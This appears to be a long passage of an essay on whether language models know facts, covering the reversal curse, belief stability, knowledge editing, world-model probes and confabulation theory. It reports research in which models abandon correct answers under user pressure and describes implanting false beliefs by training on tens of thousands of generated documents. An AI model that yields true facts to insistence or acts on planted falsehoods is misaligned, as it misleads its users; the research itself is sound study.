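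The reversal curse has since shrunk but not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on reversed questions, so they could recognise answers they had trouble producing. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes how reasoning can help. A model proposes a name, recalls the description that goes with it, and stops if this matches the description in the question. The method still worked less well than putting the fact in the prompt.

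A model that can state a fact in both directions may still hold two separate associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to recover hidden words, which made them better at answering reversed questions. Accuracy on these questions fell to zero if the training never required a model to predict the name being asked for. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than other pairs of facts, although the researchers looked only for linear relations.

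People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet fluently but stumble saying it backwards, yet we still say they know it. A failed reversal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the fact in the forward direction. It counts more heavily against the model under definitions like Sartwell's, which require a believer to connect a belief with what follows from it.

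Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if most of a model's answers are right on each of four questions, two direct and two reversed. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and either let it continue or asked the question in that context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, both models still failed to meet the standard for between a quarter and a third of the facts. Facts from rarely visited pages were harder to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63% of its stored facts from the least visited fifth of pages, against 85% from the most visited fifth. So a model that invents an answer about an obscure person may have the right one stored. But it can't have stored Edda Varnholt's birthday if no training text gave it.

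### Pressure from the user

A model can also give up a correct answer because someone contradicts it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then proposed the same false answer up to four times, with growing insistence and finally an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 95.8% of cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55.4%. Both models are small, and Queen and Zou found that newer chatbots have largely stopped abandoning correct answers.

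The researchers saved each conversation at the moment the model gave in and continued it in several ways. In a controlled comparison of 46 such moments, Llama 3.2 3B returned to the right answer 16 times when the whole argument stayed in the conversation, and 42 times when the researchers replaced the argument with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The model could evidently still produce the fact, but the argument made it less likely to. The same comparison showed no clear effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested. Across twelve alternative wordings of the challenge, the average rate of giving in was 13 to 29 percentage points lower, depending on the model, so a single figure is a poor measure of a model's resistance.

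A model whose answers follow the facts should reject bad objections and accept good ones, so a test that includes only bad objections will reward stubbornness. Whenever a model reversed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked it the question again in two fresh conversations and kept the answer only if both agreed. With this rule, cases of persistent error across two models fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh conversations didn't include the correction.

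Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure a belief's stability by how well it fits with the model's other beliefs. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then the more fragile. For a statement P that the model believes, they define stability as

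γ(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x stands for any other statement in the test that the model believes or has no view on, and t is the lowest probability among the statements it believes. If the probability of P given x stays above t for 190 of 200 such statements, γ is 0.95. The researchers estimated these probabilities by applying probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

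Across 12 open models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers then paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. Dies and colleagues caution that a wrong judgment that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable, so a high γ does not indicate that a belief is true.

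### Editing a fact and checking its consequences

If a model believes that Canberra is the capital, rather than merely associating two words, changing that belief should change others. Several techniques alter a few of a network's internal weights so that it gives a new answer to one question. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, devised six tests of whether the consequences follow. We can adapt five of them to an edit that makes Sydney the capital of Australia:

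| What the test checks | Question after the edit | Answer if the edit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country has Sydney as its capital? | Australia |
| Facts about the new answer | In which state is Australia's capital? | New South Wales |
| Facts that lead to the subject | What is the capital of the country where Uluru stands? | Sydney |
| Other names for the subject | What is the capital of the Commonwealth of Australia? | Sydney |
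| Facts that should stay the same | What is Australia's currency? | The Australian dollar |

The sixth test covers relations with several right answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, the model should still list his sister Tyka Nelson.

Cohen and colleagues found that editing usually changed the target fact but often failed to change the facts that follow from it. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that questions combining two facts, like the one about Uluru, are especially hard. Huang, Liu and colleagues applied five editing methods to GPT-J, a small older model, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). On average, about 63% of the related facts changed as they should, but about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM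 Knowledge Updating* (2026) traced such damage up to five links away from the updated fact and found that it persisted more at long range in larger models.

These failures could mean that models store facts as unconnected associations, or that the editing methods are clumsy. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) supports the second explanation, at least in part. Its analysis suggests that an edit spreads to facts stored in similar places in the network, even if they are logically unrelated to the edit or contradict it. Cohen and colleagues also got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the network. A model that can work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt has the necessary connections, even if editing its weights doesn't produce the same consequences.

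### Changing the texts without changing the world

Training on new documents changes a model more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

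One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers tested whether the trained models would use the higher temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether the false fact would affect their estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the implanted facts, the models acted and reasoned as if they were true. This is some evidence against Broersen's view that nothing connects what a chatbot states with what it does, since changing what the models had learned also changed their behaviour.

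Most of the beliefs also held up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and told them to reason from first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. When a second model pointed out contradictions in debates, the trained models often argued back. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model trained on the baking documents acknowledged the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F. By contrast, models that had only been given a false fact as an instruction often abandoned it under pressure.

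Implanting a claim worked less well when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers' probes could also distinguish such claims from real knowledge, though they did not detect the most plausible false claims. Unlike a false claim about gravity, which conflicts with a great deal of other text, forged documents about Edda Varnholt's birthday would conflict with almost none.

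The experiment separates two things that usually change together. The world stayed as it was, the texts changed, and the models followed the texts. For a model without a search tool or other instruments, text is the only route by which a fact such as the location of a capital can reach it. The probability that it would assert a claim p even if p were false is therefore

P(says p | p false) = Σ P(says p | texts t) × P(texts t | p false)

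where the sum runs over the bodies of text the model might have learned from. Slocum and colleagues' experiment bears on how closely a model follows its texts. How closely the texts follow the world depends on the people who write and correct them, and no experiment on the model can measure that.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model asserts a claim 95% of the time if its texts affirm it and 5% of the time if they deny it. If Australia's capital were not Canberra, there would be only a tiny chance, say one in a thousand, that encyclopaedias, laws and maps would still name Canberra. The model would then say "Canberra" only about 5% of the time. The myth that people use only 10% of their brains, by contrast, spread because it is appealing, and people would repeat it whether or not it was true. If texts have a 90% chance of affirming such a claim when it is false, the same model, with nothing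 about it changed, would assert the claim 86% of the time.

The answer "Canberra" can be sensitive to the facts even though the model relies on its training texts. Nozick's condition concerns what the model would answer if the capital were somewhere else. In the most similar situations where that is true, nobody forges 40,000 documents to hide it, so the texts would name the other city. Forged documents could mislead the model, but they could also mislead a person who had never been to Australia.

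The myth about the brain is a mild case, because many writers have debunked it and a current chatbot will probably say that it is false. Full Fact found that chatbots avoided the central falsehoods on the topics it tested. A model may reject a myth only because people corrected it. If nobody had, the model would probably state the myth as firmly as it states the capital. If such a claim then turned out to be true, the model would be right by coincidence.

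### One belief behind sixteen answers

Whether a model has a belief is a separate question from whether that belief is sensitive to the facts. Interpretationists say a model has a belief if attributing it predicts the model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on models' dispositions to act inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder (2026) have since supplied some of the missing evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its other answers.

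The tests covered 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and assessed whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

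Each case came with 16 prompts. Three required an estimate of how likely the event was, given as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice among ranges. The other 13 required decisions, and one of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Four included an instruction to act if the probability exceeded a threshold, four offered a bet, and four specified how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm. To maximise its expected result, a model should take a bet that wins r points or loses 1 if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that estimates a patient's risk at 15% should therefore accept the bets that win 9 or 19 points and refuse those that win 2 or 4.

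Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. The model's stated probability varies around z, and its decisions follow

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), and α and β are constants fitted for each prompt. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They fitted the formula on some cases, and on new cases inferred z from the three reports of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the reports from the decisions.

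For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Their decisions also remained predictable when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third, or left out one way of framing the decision. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no noticeable difference.

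Framing affected the weaker models more. They often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they needed for an equivalent decision described in terms of thresholds or costs. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, came closest to acting at the thresholds in its instructions.

A model's belief depends partly on the reasoning it has just written. In another test, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several pieces of reasoning about each case, and the researchers asked for probabilities after each one. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. A model may therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations that begin with the same evidence.

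The main result is good evidence that capable models have stable degrees of belief, in the interpretationist's sense. It can't show that the beliefs are true, because it compares a model's answers only with its other answers. A model that consistently judged healthy patients sick and sick patients healthy would be just as predictable. A supplementary check used the true outcomes, but only to see whether the decisions contained information about those outcomes that z did not.

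Predictability may not be enough for belief, either. A spreadsheet that computed a risk score from a patient's age and applied the right threshold would pass the test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also supplied the evidence in the prompt, so the results don't directly show how a model treats something it learned in training, such as the capital of Australia.

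### A protocol for one claim

A reader can apply most of these tests to a single claim in an afternoon. The tests are meant to be run with web search and memory turned off, and with a new conversation for each question unless a step says otherwise.

1. Write down the claim and the most plausible false alternative, for instance "Canberra" and "Sydney". Check the truth in a source that doesn't depend on a chatbot.
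2. Ask for the answer 20 times, using at least four wordings. If all 20 answers agree, it is reasonable to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model gives a different answer to such questions less than 14% of the time.
3. Reverse the question. If the model fails, offer the right answer among several others, which shows whether it can recognise what it couldn't recall.
4. Propose the false alternative and insist on it. If the model gives in, ask again in a new conversation. Then find a question that it gets wrong and correct it with good evidence. A model that gives in both times may simply be following the user, and one that resists both times is too stubborn to follow the facts.
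5. Ask three questions whose answers depend on the claim without mentioning it, and set one practical task, such as planning a visit to the national parliament.
6. Ask how probable the claim is, then offer bets on it in separate conversations. For a claim the model is nearly sure of, bet on the false alternative instead, and check whether it accepts only when the winnings justify the risk.
7. Work out who would have noticed if the claim were false, and whether they would have written about it where the model could learn from it. For a fact that has changed, such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital, compare models trained before and after the change.

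The first six steps can reveal a guess, a fragile answer or a firmly held mistake. Only the seventh gives evidence about whether the model would have answered differently if the facts had been different, and most of the work in that step is researching the claim's sources.

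## Testing whether a model contains a map of the world

A chatbot that correctly says Canberra is further south than Sydney may have learned this from a text that compared them, or its network may hold something like coordinates for both cities and compare those. Coordinates would take far less storage, since 1,000 cities need only 2,000 numbers, while a list of answers for every pair would need 499,500 entries. They would also let the network compare cities that no text has compared, so it would not merely be repeating what it had read.

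Researchers call such a structure a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate the idea with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera supplies an image x, and its network computes a motion f(x). The network uses a world model if this computation splits into two steps,

f(x) = g(m(x))

where m(x) is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and g works out the motion from that position alone. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, in which the structure simply follows from the data or the task. To show that a network has a world model, then, researchers must find m(x) among its internal states and show that its output depends on it.

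### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as D6 or C4, with no rules and no picture of the board. At the start of training, its tokens for neighbouring squares were no more alike than any others.

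After training, the model's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The model had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong when they applied it to a version of Othello-GPT with random weights.

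To test whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues changed its internal states mid-computation until the probe reported that one disc had the opposite colour, while leaving the list of moves the same. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal and missing moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. None of the training games could have led to those boards, so the network can't have picked up the right moves for them in training. This is strong evidence that it works out its moves from an internal board.

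Linear probes, which can only add up weighted numbers, had misread at least a fifth of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A probe for "black" therefore has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board with a single addition at each layer,

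x′ = x + αv

where x is the internal state, v is the direction that stands for, say, "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the strength of the push. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares may be legal moves that late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules can find them. Yet editing the board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

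Models with other architectures also learn to represent the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models represented the board in similar ways.

### Places and dates inside Llama 2

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map in Llama 2, a family of general language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded its internal state at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from that state. They did the same for dates, and tested the probes on names not used to train them. For the largest model, the table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the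 probes' predictions account for.

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.885 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 0.746 |

The low score for New York fits the pattern that models learn rare facts poorly, since few texts give the location of a particular school or bridge in the city.

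The high scores might come partly from what the probe learned in training. Suppose the network stores only which country each place is in. A probe trained on thousands of places could learn the coordinates of the middle of each country and give a fairly good latitude for Canberra, even though the network didn't store where any country is. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. The average rose from 7% to 16% when countries were left out, still much better than the 50% expected by chance. The probe usually put a missing country in the right position relative to other countries, but not in its exact location. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence that the network itself has the map.

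Even if a probe can read the information, the network may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives the example of a pond into which someone throws block letters that spell a word. An observer with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent or use the word.

Interventions provide the missing evidence. If a network relies on its code for a place or a date, editing that code alone should change its answers. Gurnee and Tegmark held a single date-sensitive neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model at various values while the model completed sentences of the form "this song was written in 19…". This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. The 2025 paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reports that, in a similar test of location by Chen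 and co-authors, pushing a model's internal state for a city away from the right coordinates made the model markedly worse at naming the city's country.

An intervention can mislead too. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) pushed a model's internal state in a direction such as "right" just before the model stated where an object was. The answer matched the push 74.3% of the time. The push may have moved the object on an internal map, or it may just have made the word "right" more likely. The Othello edits are more convincing because changing one disc altered a whole set of moves in the way the rules require.

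The same edit can also have different effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that one intervention pushed a model's answers about chakras one way in an empty prompt and the opposite way after a long conversation on the subject. Researchers therefore have to check whether a direction has the same effect outside the contexts they tested.

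### Valid turns and impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points and another from random walks. Both gave a legal next turn almost every time. On new trips, the transformer trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

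A high share of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A column is hardly ever full, so a program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A network with a correct map would treat them as legal in both cases and score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

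Next, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, since adding them to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. Finally, they sometimes replaced a network's turn with another legal one, forcing it to take a detour.

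| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver who knew the streets could handle any of these detours. The network trained on shortest routes failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour, presumably because the taxis in its training data were rarely off an efficient route.

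The random-walk network does have a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined its internal states in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from these states with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also edited the network's internal record of the taxi's position, moving it to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial. To check the streets, they inserted an intersection and a turn into the network's internal states and looked at which other intersection became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of the streets and in the top five for 93%.

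They also found an internal compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they fixed it to north, the taxi drove north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A network can have a map without being able to find a route, and vice versa.

The impossible streets arose because the network sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. This happened mostly on long rides while the taxi was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the mapping test but only 0.1% of the training data. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The errors therefore weren't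 random, so comparing them with random errors couldn't rule out a good map.

The stricter test was also misleading here. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the network had placed the taxi correctly at the end of both routes. Its errors came later, on long and unusual continuations. So neither legal turns nor a faulty map drawn from a network's outputs proves whether the network's internal map is accurate.

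When the network loses track of the taxi's position, it still produces a turn in the same form as a correct one. These errors resemble confabulation, and they can occur even in a model that contains an accurate map.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing what kept them in orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network acquires Kepler's kind of understanding or Newton's. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the planets' positions at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999.

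To find out what the network had learned, they used a transfer test, which trains a network briefly on a new task that depends on the same underlying facts. Let φ(x) be the true state of the world after a sequence x, and m(x) the network's answer on the new task. If the network works from the true state, then

φ(x) = φ(x′) implies m(x) = m(x′)

even for sequences that were not in the new training data. Its answers should usually also differ when the states differ. A network that has only learned to continue orbits has no reason to follow this pattern.

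The new task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. In one sample of solar systems, it found that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Other samples produced different formulas, equally meaningless. When they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

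Accurate predictions don't show that a network has the right model, because several models can predict the same data equally well and still differ in their other predictions. Researchers use transfer tests to look for those differences, but a single failed test doesn't show what went wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found two causes in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and began training with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned their order only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force. Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so the network would learn to recover from its own errors.

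The other cause was that the network could see too much of the past. Newton's law needs only the last two positions to predict the next one. With a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, and a is its acceleration, which depends only on that position and the sun's mass. A network with a long record of positions can fit an ellipse to them instead. Liu and colleagues varied how many positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity.

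| Positions the network could see | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network that was given 100 positions also predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. It modeled the orbits correctly, but not the force behind them. Whether a network has "the right model" therefore depends on what we want to use it for. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their results show which quantities someone could read from each network. Researchers would need interventions to show that the networks used those quantities.

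Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. They were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so this resembles Broersen's example of a chatbot that recites the rules of chess and then breaks them. But the test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

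Their transfer tests on Othello gave a more mixed result. Networks that had learned the game had learned a good deal about the board, especially the parts that mattered for their next move. They tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. One network, trained to draw the board, often drew it wrongly in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Even so, learning the game helped with other tasks. A transformer that had learned Othello identified the player with more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

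### Maps and local rules in general models

A general language model is harder to examine than a network trained only on Othello or taxi routes, because nobody can write down the whole world it should represent. Researchers have to test one subject at a time. As of 2026, they have mostly found partial maps mixed with rules that work only in particular cases.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested how models follow spatial descriptions in a prompt. Probes could read some of the positions from the models' internal states, with an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Transferring internal states from one problem to another shifted the answers accordingly, so the models did use this information. But the information faded quickly, and the models used largely separate codes for relations such as "left of", for orientation and for coordinates. A person or a rat, by contrast, can use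 one mental map for many purposes.

Other results favour local rules more clearly. The correct way to decide whether 3 kilometres is more than 900 metres is to convert both to the same unit and compare them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested which better predicted models' answers and their responses to interventions: this method, or simpler rules that use the numbers or the units separately. The simpler rules were better predictors. Claude also added 36 and 59 by combining special-purpose steps, although it got the right sum.

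A model can use maps and rules together. Robertson (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, asked models how much various pulley systems multiply the applied force. The models' estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which suggests that they were counting pulleys rather than working out how each system would move. But they could also tell a working system from one with its parts placed at random, so they seemed to represent roughly where the parts were in relation to each other.

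Keeping a changing world consistent is harder still. *World Agent* (September 2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running by recording each event and letting its consequences limit what could happen next. The models' scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking what caused what. The test measured only behaviour, and the taxi study shows why we can't determine from such failures what a model represents internally.

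The evidence therefore supports neither the claim that language models contain only correlations between words nor the claim that each contains one coherent model of the world. Outside researchers can't edit the internal states of the strongest commercial models, so the evidence may understate what those models contain.

### What a map adds to knowledge

If a model uses a map to answer questions about Canberra, its answers about distances, directions and neighbouring cities all depend on the same structure, so it has more than a stock of separate sentences. It can connect one fact with others and use it in new situations, which meets some of the criteria philosophers set for knowledge. For facts of this kind, it is implausible that only luck separates a true answer from an invented one.

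But a map can describe a place that doesn't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research showing that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the geography of Middle-earth. A network could learn that geography from the text and use it to plan a journey and answer new questions about Middle-earth.

A map of the world could even make a model's made-up answers more convincing. For example, it might help the model invent a birth year for Edda Varnholt that fits the rest of her life.

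Even an accurate map that a model uses can go out of date. Suppose New York reverses a one-way street. The taxi network's map still matches the streets it learned from, and the network still uses it to choose turns, but it sends drivers the wrong way. This happens because the network stores the streets of Manhattan in its weights, which don't change after training. Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem with its board, because the text it receives includes every move that changes the board. If the city later restored the street's original direction, the taxi network's answer would be right again, but only by luck, like the outdated model's answer "Astana".

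## Theories on which human thinking is itself decoding

Language models generate each answer afresh instead of looking it up, and some writers therefore call all of the models' answers confabulations. Several theories of the brain imply that people do much the same, keeping a compact code and building what they see, say or remember from it each time. If any of these theories is right, generation can't distinguish confabulation from knowledge, because people would generate both.

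Decoding here means turning a compact internal state into explicit output. Neuroscientists more often use the word for reading a person's mental state from recordings of the brain. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, did this with five kinds of recording, including fMRI scans, and produced text that kept the main characters and events of stories people had heard. Such a decoder is a program that researchers train. Like a probe on a language model, it shows that an outsider can extract the information, but it doesn't show that the brain reads its own states this way.

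### The duck test

The neural-network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen thought that all thinking consists of one operation, which he called confabulation. In *Confabulation Theory* (2007), he divides the human cortex and thalamus into about 4,000 modules. Each module describes one attribute of things, such as colour or name, using thousands of symbols, each made up of about 60 neurons. When two symbols in different modules meaningfully occur together, a link forms between them. To take a step of thought, a module adds up the input each of its symbols receives through these links, and the symbol with the largest total wins. The winner can then serve as an assumed fact in later competitions.

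Hecht-Nielsen used the word "confabulation" for every such competition, including those that reach true conclusions. If he was right, saying that a language model confabulates everything would not distinguish it from a person.

He proposed that the winning conclusion c is the one that maximises p(assumed facts | c), a quantity he called cogency and statisticians call likelihood. He compared this to the duck test. If something walks, swims and quacks like a duck, we call it a duck, because being a duck would make those facts more likely than anything else would. A more familiar rule picks the conclusion that is most probable given the facts. By Bayes' theorem,

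p(c | facts) = p(facts | c) × p(c) / p(facts)

Since p(facts) is the same for every candidate, the two rules can give different results only because of p(c), which measures how common a conclusion is in general.

One of Hecht-Nielsen's examples is the phrase "company rules forbid taking", which could continue with "the" or "naps". Suppose the phrase occurs 100 times in a body of text, with these invented counts:

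| | "the" | "naps" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the word anywhere | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Occurrences right after the phrase | 50 | 10 |
| Cogency, p(phrase \| word) | 0.00005 | 0.1 |
| Probability, p(word \| phrase) | 50% | 10% |

"Naps" is 2,000 times as cogent as "the", but only a fifth as probable. Pretraining rewards a language model for matching the probabilities in the last row. A program that always took the most probable token would print "the", and one that sampled would print "naps" one time in ten. So a language model doesn't confabulate in Hecht-Nielsen's sense, because it chooses words by probability, the rule he rejected.

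His evidence that people follow the other rule was an informal poll, in which people typically completed the phrase with "naps", and "paper is made from" with "wood", although "the" also fits and is far more common. He admitted the result might not be statistically significant. People may also have thought he wanted a word that finished the phrase, which "the" doesn't do.

Better evidence comes from a 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave people a description of someone from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely the person was to be an engineer. The answers hardly changed when the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers instead of the reverse. People seemed to judge how well the description fitted an engineer and neglect how common engineers were, much as a maximiser of cogency would. This can lead to bad conclusions. For example, if a rare disease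 always causes a cough and a cold causes one 60% of the time, someone maximising cogency would choose the rare disease over a cold for anyone who coughs.

Nobody could learn the cogency of every combination of facts, because most combinations never occur. Hecht-Nielsen's modules therefore use pairs. For four facts a₁ to a₄, which together make up A, they maximise the product p(a₁ | c) p(a₂ | c) p(a₃ | c) p(a₄ | c). He related this product to cogency with an equation that he called the fundamental theorem of cognition:

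p(A | c)⁴ = [p(A, c)/p(a₁, c)] × [p(A, c)/p(a₂, c)] × [p(A, c)/p(a₃, c)] × [p(A, c)/p(a₄, c)] × p(a₁ | c) p(a₂ | c) p(a₃ | c) p(a₄ | c)

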